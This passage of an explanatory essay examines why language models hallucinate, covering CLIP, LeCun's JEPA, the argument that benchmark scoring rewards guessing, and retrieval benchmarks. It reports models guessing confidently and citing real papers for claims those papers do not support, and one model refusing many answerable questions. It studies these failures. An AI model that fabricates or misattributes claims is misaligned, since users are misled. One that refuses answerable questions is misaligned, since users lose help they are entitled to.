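where sᵢⱼ is the similarity score of image *i* and caption *j*. The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for image *i*, and the second is the probability of choosing the right image for caption *i*. Here are invented scores for two pairs:

| | "A dog on the grass" | "A cat on a sofa" |
|---|---|---|
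| Photo of the dog | 3 | 1 |
| Photo of the cat | 2 | 3 |

For the dog photo, the probability of the right caption is e³ ÷ (e³ + e¹), or 0.88. For the cat photo, it is e³ ÷ (e² + e³), or 0.73. Down the columns, the probability of the right photo is 0.73 for the dog caption and 0.88 for the cat caption. The penalty is the average of −ln *p* over the four probabilities, or about 0.22. Training reduces it by raising the two 3s relative to the other scores.

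Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on text and a separate set of unlabelled photos. They argued that it could not work out how many dogs in a picture were jumping, because nothing in its training paired the words with the photos. They accepted that a model might learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the data reflect what people meant.

But the penalty depends on which caption came with which image, not on whether the caption is true. If a website had swapped the two captions above, the same scores would give a penalty of about 1.72, and training would teach the model to match the dog photo with "A cat on a sofa". Captions can therefore pass on falsehoods, as other text can. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider CLIP a worse candidate for reference than a text-only model trained on human feedback, because nothing in CLIP's training rewards it for describing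 the world correctly.

### LeCun's world models

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks attaching images to a language model does not go far enough. In talks he has compared the data that children and language models receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes per second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the comparison probably overstates how much a child can learn from seeing. LeCun thinks the repetition helps, because a system can learn to predict only what has some regularity.

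He also blames next-token prediction for false output. If each token had a probability *e* of making the answer irreversibly wrong, an answer of *n* tokens would stay correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, that is about 37%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Models can correct a mistake later in the same answer, so the argument does not show that long answers must go wrong.

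As an alternative, LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a system that learns to predict how the world will change, including in response to its own actions. The system would predict an abstract description of what comes next rather than every pixel of a video, because details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree are unpredictable and rarely matter. LeCun calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

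One encoder turns the current scene *x* into a vector, and another does the same for the later scene *y*. A predictor receives the first vector, an action *a* and a variable *z* that stands for whatever the scene does not reveal. Training reduces

D( Pred(Enc(*x*), *a*, *z*), Enc(*y*) ),

the distance between the predicted vector and the actual one. Suppose the vector had just two entries, a glass's height in metres and 1 or 0 for whether it is whole. Pushing the glass off a table should change (0.8, 1) to (0, 0), wherever the pieces land. A prediction of (0, 1), an unbroken glass on the floor, would be off by 1. The entries in a real system have no such neat labels.

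An encoder could make prediction perfectly accurate by giving every scene the same vector, but the vectors would then contain no information about the scenes. Developers prevent this by, for instance, penalising vectors that vary too little. To plan, the system predicts the results of different sequences of actions and chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

Meta tested part of this idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan simple robot-arm movements, such as picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere, in laboratories it had not seen in training. This is evidence that video helps with physical planning, but not that it reduces false statements. To catch a false sentence about a falling glass, a system would also have to translate the sentence into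 a state that it could compare with its prediction of what the glass would do.

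## The view that training rewards guessing

The remedies described so far all add something to a language model, such as documents, a database, rules or images. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, then at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology think much of the fault lies in how developers train and score models. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

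Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pretraining leads a model to fabricate even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that the usual tests then reward a guess over "I don't know". Their revised version for *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds an experiment.

### Why error-free text still leads to fabrication

A program can easily avoid stating falsehoods by always outputting "I don't know" or by copying sentences from a text that contains no errors. Such a program would not do well at pretraining, which rewards giving high probability to new text from the same source. The theorem is about models that do this reasonably well after training on a limited amount of text.

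The proof compares producing statements with the simpler task of sorting them into valid and invalid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. In the sorting test, half the statements come from the training distribution, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half come at random from E. Any language model can take this test. If it gives a statement a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the statement counts as valid. Otherwise it counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

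err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_sort is the share of test statements it sorts wrongly, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

Suppose the only possible statements give the birthdays of 1,000 people, and the text mentions everyone equally often. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and gives each of those true statements a probability of 1 in 1,000. It has no information about the other 200 people, so it spreads the remaining 0.2 of probability evenly over 200 × 365 = 73,000 statements. Each gets slightly less than the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the model sorts all 200 true statements among them as errors. These are a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_sort is 10%. The theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 1 ÷ 364, or 19.7%.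 The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364 ÷ 365, or 19.9%.

The general proof covers two kinds of sorting mistake. If an error gets a probability above the threshold, the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears in the sorting test. If valid statements fall below the threshold, as in the example, the total probability the model gives to all statements below the threshold is still roughly correct. Too few of those statements are valid to account for much of that total, so most of it goes to errors.

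The word "about" allows for δ, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to shrink this gap, because rescaling a total that is too high or too low would reduce the cross-entropy penalty. A model that never makes an error must have a large δ. Kalai and colleagues do not conclude that fabrication is inevitable. A database of questions and answers with a calculator attached, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else, would never fabricate, though it would predict text poorly.

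### Facts that appear only once

How much a model fabricates depends on how many facts its training text left out. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala estimated this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two other people once each, in their obituaries. Two of the ten mentions, or 20%, are of a birthday that appears only once. Turing's method uses that share to estimate the chance that the next mention will be of somebody new. A model cannot work out a birthday it has never seen, so a calibrated one should get roughly 20% wrong. The facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing, and the model may remember both obituaries perfectly.

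Kalai and colleagues extended this result to models that answer questions and to training text that includes "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ s − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for birthdays. With a billion examples, s = 20% and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18.9%. With ten thousand examples, the third term alone is about 90%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

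The *Nature* version cites follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the relationship. But the bound covers only arbitrary facts, which no pattern would reveal. It gives no information about the capitals of countries, which all appear many times and which models rarely get wrong. It also doesn't explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication. Most publications appear in several places, such as journals and personal web pages, so the share that appear only once should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles, and concede that a database built from the same training text would be more reliable, which supports the case for knowledge graphs.

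The theorem also doesn't cover falsehoods inherited from the training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no separate notion of truth, and a fact is whatever the source documents can contain. If Wikipedia had the wrong unemployment rate for Alder County, the wrong rate would count as the fact. The later papers instead assume that the training text is correct, and predict higher error rates when it is not.

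### The expected score of a guess

Training after pretraining could teach a model to decline when it is uncertain, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual marking scheme works against this. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are

guess: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

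abstain: 0

Guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Even a random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, the expected score of a guess becomes *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only when

*p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*).

The last column of this table gives the expected score when the model has a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Expected score of a guess at 60% |
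|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may score 3 or 4, while a fair answer that contains fabrications may score 5 or 6. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put OpenAI's o4-mini, which answered 20.6% correctly, above GPT-5-mini, which answered 16.0% correctly. But o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly, compared with only 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most questions.

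Developers use benchmark scores to choose data and training methods, so such scores plausibly encourage guessing. But Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules to see whether the fabrications changed. The arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's expected score, but it does not show how much of today's fabrication results from that incentive.

### Telling the model the penalty

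Tests that penalise wrong answers already exist. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, and doing this in the main benchmarks rather than in separate hallucination tests that few people look at. A model can then guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

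Their experiment tested whether such scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and declines otherwise. The experiment used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In each cell below, the first number is without the safeguard and the second is with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no marking scheme stated | Average score, penalty of 1 stated |
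|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares about accuracy would leave it out. When the scoring includes the penalty, the safeguard raises every model's score. This gain seems to come mostly from the penalty itself, not from telling the models about it. When the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the models, the safeguard still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. GPT-5 also scored higher without the safeguard when it was told about the penalty (0.18 instead of 0.05).

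At higher stakes, when the stated penalty was equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question, which makes tests with unstated rules closer to ordinary use.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test that the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, already penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and revises or removes ambiguous ones. For example, it dropped a question about the output of a copper mine at a copper price of 70 cents a pound.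 To make sure the questions are hard enough, the agent also tries them on models from several companies.

The instructions do not state how large the penalty is. Since the index deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, guessing raises the expected score when a model is more than 50% confident. In the original test by Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of only 4.8, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 had slightly higher accuracy, 39% against 36%. GPT-5 scored lower on the index because of its 81% hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it did not get right.

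Scores have risen a great deal since then. The April 2026 figures below come from *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, and the later ones from Artificial Analysis (2026) and its leaderboards. For OpenAI's models, the two columns come from different reasoning settings.

| Model | Tested | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 36% | 26 |
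| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | April 2026 | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 73% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 51% | 44 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of the three April models, 57%, but the lowest index. OpenAI's next models show that the habit of guessing can change quickly. The hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. According to Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the index stayed level.

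In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, are not comparable with those in the table. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% correctly, but its score implies that it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon would stay ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with any penalty above about half a point per wrong answer, but would fall behind if only accuracy counted.

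These results partly fit the diagnosis, because models with similar knowledge differ enormously in how often they guess, so missing facts alone do not explain fabrication. It is harder to tell whether scoring causes these differences. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its main index and dropped MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. This is roughly the kind of reform Kalai and colleagues want. Since then, some rates of guessing have fallen sharply and others have risen, and the companies have not published enough about their training to explain why.

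OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later that day 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Both figures are far below the 51%, but they use a different measure, so they do not contradict it.

### Whether a model can tell what it knows

Rewarding abstention can work well only if the model can distinguish the facts it has learned from those it has not. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that making this distinction can be easier than learning the facts. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

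GPT-5-mini's behaviour provides some evidence for this view. When Kalai and colleagues told the model that only correct answers would earn credit, it almost entirely stopped declining to answer. It answered about another 62% of the SimpleQA questions, but its accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. Roughly nine in ten of the added answers were therefore not correct, so it had mostly been right to decline.

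There is also evidence from inside the models. Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues as showing that a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, help predict whether its answer will be accurate. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced part of a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer were active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppressed them. When the researchers artificially activated these familiar-name features for an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model answered that he played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer. It also suggests that a model can fabricate an answer when a name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact requested.

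Another signal is whether the answer stays the same when the question is repeated. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Random sampling alone determined whether it gave the right protein variant or a wrong one. Their method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy −Σ *q* ln *q*, where *q* is each group's share. The entropy is ln 5, or 1.61, if ten answers about Alder County split evenly among five rates, and zero if all ten give the same rate. But a model that has learned the brochure's 2.9% may repeat it all ten times, and Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude such consistent errors from what they try to detect.

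Tests of abstention can also mislead. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small and medium-sized open models on a closed-book mix of ordinary questions and unanswerable ones, many about invented people or events. Qwen3-8B declined every unanswerable question, but also 36% of the answerable ones. Qwen3.5-9B did better, declining 92% of the unanswerable questions and 6% of the answerable ones. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the unanswerable questions, and rewording the prompt changed its overall score by up to 16 percentage points.

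Meng and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that used only the letters and words in the questions. Given one unanswerable and one answerable question, it would pick out the unanswerable one about 98% of the time. Words such as "observatory" and "composer" identified many of the unanswerable questions. A model could therefore do well by reacting to the wording, and Meng and colleagues do not treat a high abstention rate as proof of self-knowledge.

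### The missing fact

The obvious reply from people who favour retrieval or knowledge graphs is that "I don't know" does not help much when someone asks for the unemployment rate in Alder County and wants to hear 5.2%. Nobody would use a model that declined every question, even though it would never fabricate an answer.

Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces fabrication but argue that it does not remove the incentive to guess, because ordinary marking still rewards a guess when a search fails. Some questions cannot be answered by searching, such as the birthday of a person who has never made it public. Search also may not help with errors that don't come from missing facts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when the researchers asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK.

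The two remedies work better together than either side's argument suggests, because a model that can detect when it lacks an answer can search instead of guessing. Jackson and colleagues make this point about Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16% of their questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. They think such models may suit systems that pass difficult questions to outside tools, though a model also needs some knowledge to search well, for instance to interpret an acronym in the question.

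Abstention helps least with inherited falsehoods, because the rule for when to guess depends on the model's confidence. Suppose a model has seen the brochure's 2.9% on dozens of websites and gives it a 95% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the model should still answer 2.9%. It should decline only if the penalty is above 19 points. Even if it declined, the user would still need to get the correct rate from the statistics office.

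## Whether models that are given evidence stop making things up

As supporters of retrieval expect, models that can look up the answer generally fabricate far less on short questions with one right answer. In longer answers with citations, they still often cite real pages that do not support their claims.

### Short questions and well-documented subjects

The clearest gain from giving models evidence is on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 49% of them correctly without outside sources. Fan and colleagues report that the reasoning version of GPT-5 reached 95.1% with web search. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 3% of its questions are faulty, so there is almost no room for improvement.

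OpenAI tested longer answers when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* show wrong claims as a share of all factual claims. Two of the three tests come from a set called LongFact and ask for long answers about concepts and about particular objects. The third, FActScore, asks for biographies.

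| Test | GPT-5 (reasoning), closed-book → with search | o3, closed-book → with search |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% → 0.7% | 5.9% → 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% → 0.8% | 7.9% → 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% → 1.0% | 24.2% → 5.7% |

Search removed about three-quarters of the errors in biographies but less than half of those on the other two tests. This is roughly what we would expect if biographies contain more facts that rarely appear in training text. However, GPT-5's error rates were low even without search, and Fan and colleagues argue that such tests are too easy because the web covers their subjects thoroughly.

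### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard, released in February 2026, to be harder. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. One legal question asks whether a witness may testify that a mechanic accused of assault had said the night before that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30. The medical guidelines also date from before 2023, so the models had probably seen many of the sources in training.

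Each question starts a three-turn conversation. After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question. Every question except those on programming comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text, and the checker described earlier verifies the citations.

To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three fields with citations and drew five claims at random from each answer. With three answers per conversation, that gives at most 1,500 claims per field. The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims with a bad reference or unsupported content. For programming, they used all 200 conversations and scored whole answers rather than individual claims. An answer fails if it contains any invented installation command, import or function call, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`.

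| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, closed-book | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning), closed-book | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning), with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. This is good evidence that looking things up reduces false outputs, because the opening questions were the same with and without search. The follow-up questions could differ, since they depended on the model's answers.

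But with search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions and Claude's on programming both rose slightly. Differences of two or three points could easily be chance with samples of this size, so it is safest to assume that search made no difference in either case. Most of Claude's increase in programming came from Elixir, a less common language, where the rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%. GPT-5.2's rate fell in all four programming languages.

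In law, extra reasoning seems to have helped GPT-5.2 more than search did. Without search, its error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low reasoning, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. The run with search used medium reasoning, and the model did better with high reasoning and no search. Claude's error rate without search stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% across reasoning settings. Fan and colleagues note that models tend to write longer answers with more references when they reason more, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

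The comparison excludes Gemini with search because the checker could not open the links it returned. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 date from late 2025, and newer models would probably do better. With reasoning off, OpenAI's average closed-book rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, which was released about four months later.

### What a rate of 30% means

HalluHard checks citations against a strict standard, so a rate of 30% does not mean that three claims in ten are false. Under its instructions for legal claims, the checker must reject a reference if any detail in it is wrong, such as the year or the page number, and must reject the content if the source supports only part of it. A lawyer might find such a claim usable after fixing the citation. However, a claim does not count as hallucinated if a technical problem stops the checker from opening the source.

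The strictness matters most for the closed-book rates. A model that has to cite a source for every statement without looking anything up must reconstruct titles, dates and page numbers from its weights, so many of its statements may be true even though the citation is wrong. Part of the improvement with search is therefore better citing, which helps readers check the answer but is different from knowing more facts.

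The checker also makes mistakes. It agreed with the two postgraduates' consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of judgments about content. If it were as likely to misjudge supported content as unsupported content, a true rate *t* of unsupported content would produce a measured rate of 0.879*t* + 0.121(1 − *t*). Claude's measured rate on research questions was 83.9% closed-book and 29.5% with search. By this formula, the true rates would be about 95% and 23%, so errors of this kind would make the benefit of search look smaller than it is.

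### Real sources, unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report that Claude's share of bad references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% with search, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. Unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

These categories overlap because a nonexistent paper cannot support a claim. Subtracting the rate of bad references from the overall rate leaves the share of claims that cite a real, correctly described paper that does not support them.

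| Claims about research | Bad reference | Sound reference, unsupported content | No problem found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, closed-book | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2, closed-book | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

With search, GPT-5.2 got rid of most of its bad references but attributed unsupported content to real papers almost as often as before. This comparison slightly understates the improvement, because search also gave the model more sound references that it could misuse. Among claims with a sound reference, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Claude.

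This weakens the hope that citations will let users catch errors, because most of the errors that remain with search can be found only by reading the source.

### Google's tests of memory, search and faithfulness

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, present a set of tests that Google built to measure different kinds of factual accuracy. The Parametric test asks closed-book questions. In the Search test the model can use a search tool, and in the Grounding test it receives a document and has to write a long answer that stays within it. (A fourth test uses images.) These are some of the scores from December 2025, as percentages of accurate answers:

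| Model | Parametric | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 |

The first two columns come from tests with different questions, so they don't show that search more than quadrupled GPT-5 mini's accuracy. Google chose the 2,104 Parametric questions to be hard to answer from memory. It started from subjects that many users ask about, took the least common of them, and kept only questions that were difficult for a group of open models. Every answer is in Wikipedia, which was presumably in most models' training data.

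Across all 15 models in the published table, scores range from 15.8 to 76.4 on Parametric but only from 60.0 to 83.8 on Search. This may be because search makes up for much of what a weaker model doesn't know, though a different choice of questions could also narrow the range.

The Grounding column most directly tests whether evidence is enough, because the model already has the document. Even so, the best model failed on about a quarter of the answers. Models that did well on Search did not always do well on Grounding. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 20 points on Search but scored about 5 points lower on Grounding, and o3 was among the better models on Search but among the worst on Grounding.

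These failures sound worse than they are, because a single unfaithful claim fails the whole answer. Suppose an answer makes 12 claims and each has a 97% chance of staying within the document, independently of the others. The chance that all 12 do is 0.97¹², or about 69%, which is Gemini 3 Pro's score.

Fan and colleagues also object that this kind of test confuses hallucination with failure to follow instructions, since a model can fail by adding something true that it learned in training. Such an addition is a serious fault in a summary of a contract, because the reader will assume that everything in the summary is in the contract, but many readers would welcome it in an answer to a general question.

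Google's models took the first two places overall on Google's own benchmark, so the ranking calls for some caution. Google DeepMind (2025) states that Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google also owns, runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private. This makes it harder for developers to train on those questions, but the benchmark is still not independent of Google.

### Tools built on retrieval

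Vendors of legal research tools have made some of the strongest claims for retrieval, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, published in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested the LexisNexis assistant and two from Thomson Reuters, which search the companies' own legal databases rather than the open web. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, though less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from this study.

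AI search tools did worse on news in a test that Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published in March 2025. The researchers gave eight tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and they rarely declined to answer when they could not find the article. The test is weak evidence of their general accuracy, because identifying an article from an excerpt is an unusual task.

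Both tests used models that are now old. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many search results, are more recent and reach more than two billion people. Google says they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the model works from retrieved pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked this in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by entering 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 7,583 of the searches, including 64.7% of those that were questions and 9.5% of the rest.

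A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the text of the cited pages.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Supported in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars end at about 10:30 p.m.; the pages give that time for 2025 |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024; one page has 2023 |
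| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon; the pages describe a loop around it without entering orbit |
| Not addressed | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026; the pages name other sellers |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. An overview contained about 13 claims on average, so a typical one had one or two that its pages did not support. Two people checked a sample of 100 verdicts and agreed with 98 of them. In the other two, the model had overstated how well the pages supported the claim.

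The one-in-nine figure needs some qualification. Xu and colleagues could not read social media pages, which made up about one in seven citations, so a YouTube video or Facebook post may have supported some claims in the last row. When two cited pages disagree about a claim, that is arguably not the model's mistake either. But they accepted support from any page the overview cited, and the median overview cited eight. HalluHard's test is harder to pass because it checks each claim against the particular source attached to it.

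Oumi, an AI company, got a much worse result when it ran SimpleQA questions through AI Overviews. The cited sources supported only 67% of the 4,876 claims in 1,609 overviews. Oumi describes the remaining third as hallucinated, which seems too strong given its own breakdown. Of all the claims, 29% were unsupported but appeared in overviews that answered the question correctly, and only 4% were unsupported and appeared in overviews that answered incorrectly. Many of the 29% may be true claims for which the overview failed to cite a supporting page.

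According to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, Google replied that SimpleQA contains flaws and inaccurate data. That is true of a few questions, as its creators acknowledge, but a wrong reference answer does not affect whether a cited page supports a claim. The gap between the two studies more likely comes from the questions. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts that few pages mention, while news sites publish many pages about whatever people are searching for that day. The studies also used different methods to decide what counts as support.

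### Unread papers

Models sometimes make unsupported claims because they have not read the source they cite. Fan and colleagues found this especially in research, where many papers are available mainly as PDFs. The models could find links to these files but could not open them. A model that has only the title and perhaps a few lines from the search results, but must write a detailed statement with a citation, can easily fill in what a paper with that title would probably say.

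This may also explain much of the difference between the two models. Claude cited encyclopedic pages far more often, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Claude's lower rate may therefore come partly from choosing pages it could read, and a scientist who needs the original paper might prefer GPT-5.2's sources. Software that opens the files could fix much of this, but it would not help the smaller search agents that Pagadala and colleagues tested, which often did not open the right page.

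### What the model already knows

When a model is given a document, both the supplied text and what the model learned in training (its parametric knowledge) affect the probability of each next word. The two usually agree, but they can conflict. If training has made 3.6% a likely rate for Alder County and the retrieved table has 5.2%, the model may write either figure and link to the table.

Something similar may have happened with Artemis II. Many texts about Moon missions describe spacecraft in orbit, and the overview described Artemis II that way too, although its sources ruled out a lunar orbit. Nobody has traced the computation behind that sentence, so the model may instead have paraphrased "loop around" carelessly.

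Fan and colleagues suggest why a model's memory is a particularly bad guide to the contents of a source. Websites repeat the titles of papers and the names of software functions many times, but the details of a paper's findings usually appear only in the full text. A model can therefore reproduce a title well enough to cite the paper but reproduce its findings only vaguely. Similarly, in programming, models invented function calls more often than packages.

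Joren and colleagues found that models also fill gaps from memory when the retrieved text lacks the answer. The largest group of unsupported claims in AI Overviews, those that no readable cited page addressed, fits this pattern. These claims were more than twice as common as claims that the pages contradicted, which suggests that adding to the evidence is a bigger problem than misreading it.

Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions to test when models without search decline to answer. Some were about things that do not exist, such as a glaciated peak called Mount Everbriar, and others were about real but obscure things, such as a painting in a local gallery or a paper with six citations. The models declined questions about invented paintings and papers more often than questions about real, little-known ones. Fan and colleagues think obscure works appear in the training data just enough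 for a model to guess, but too little for it to guess correctly. This is a problem for systems in which the model decides when to search, because it may guess at obscure facts instead of looking them up.

Reasoning helped GPT-5.2, which declined to answer significantly more often with it than without it, especially on the obscure questions. The DeepSeek models declined less often with reasoning.

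### Mistakes that carry over

A conversation adds another source of error, because the model receives its own earlier answers along with each new question. In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, and they often saw models repeat an earlier wrong citation.

In closed-book research conversations, models sometimes repeated bad references from their first answer in later ones. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166, or about 20%. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or about 4%, and most other models' rates were closer to Claude's.

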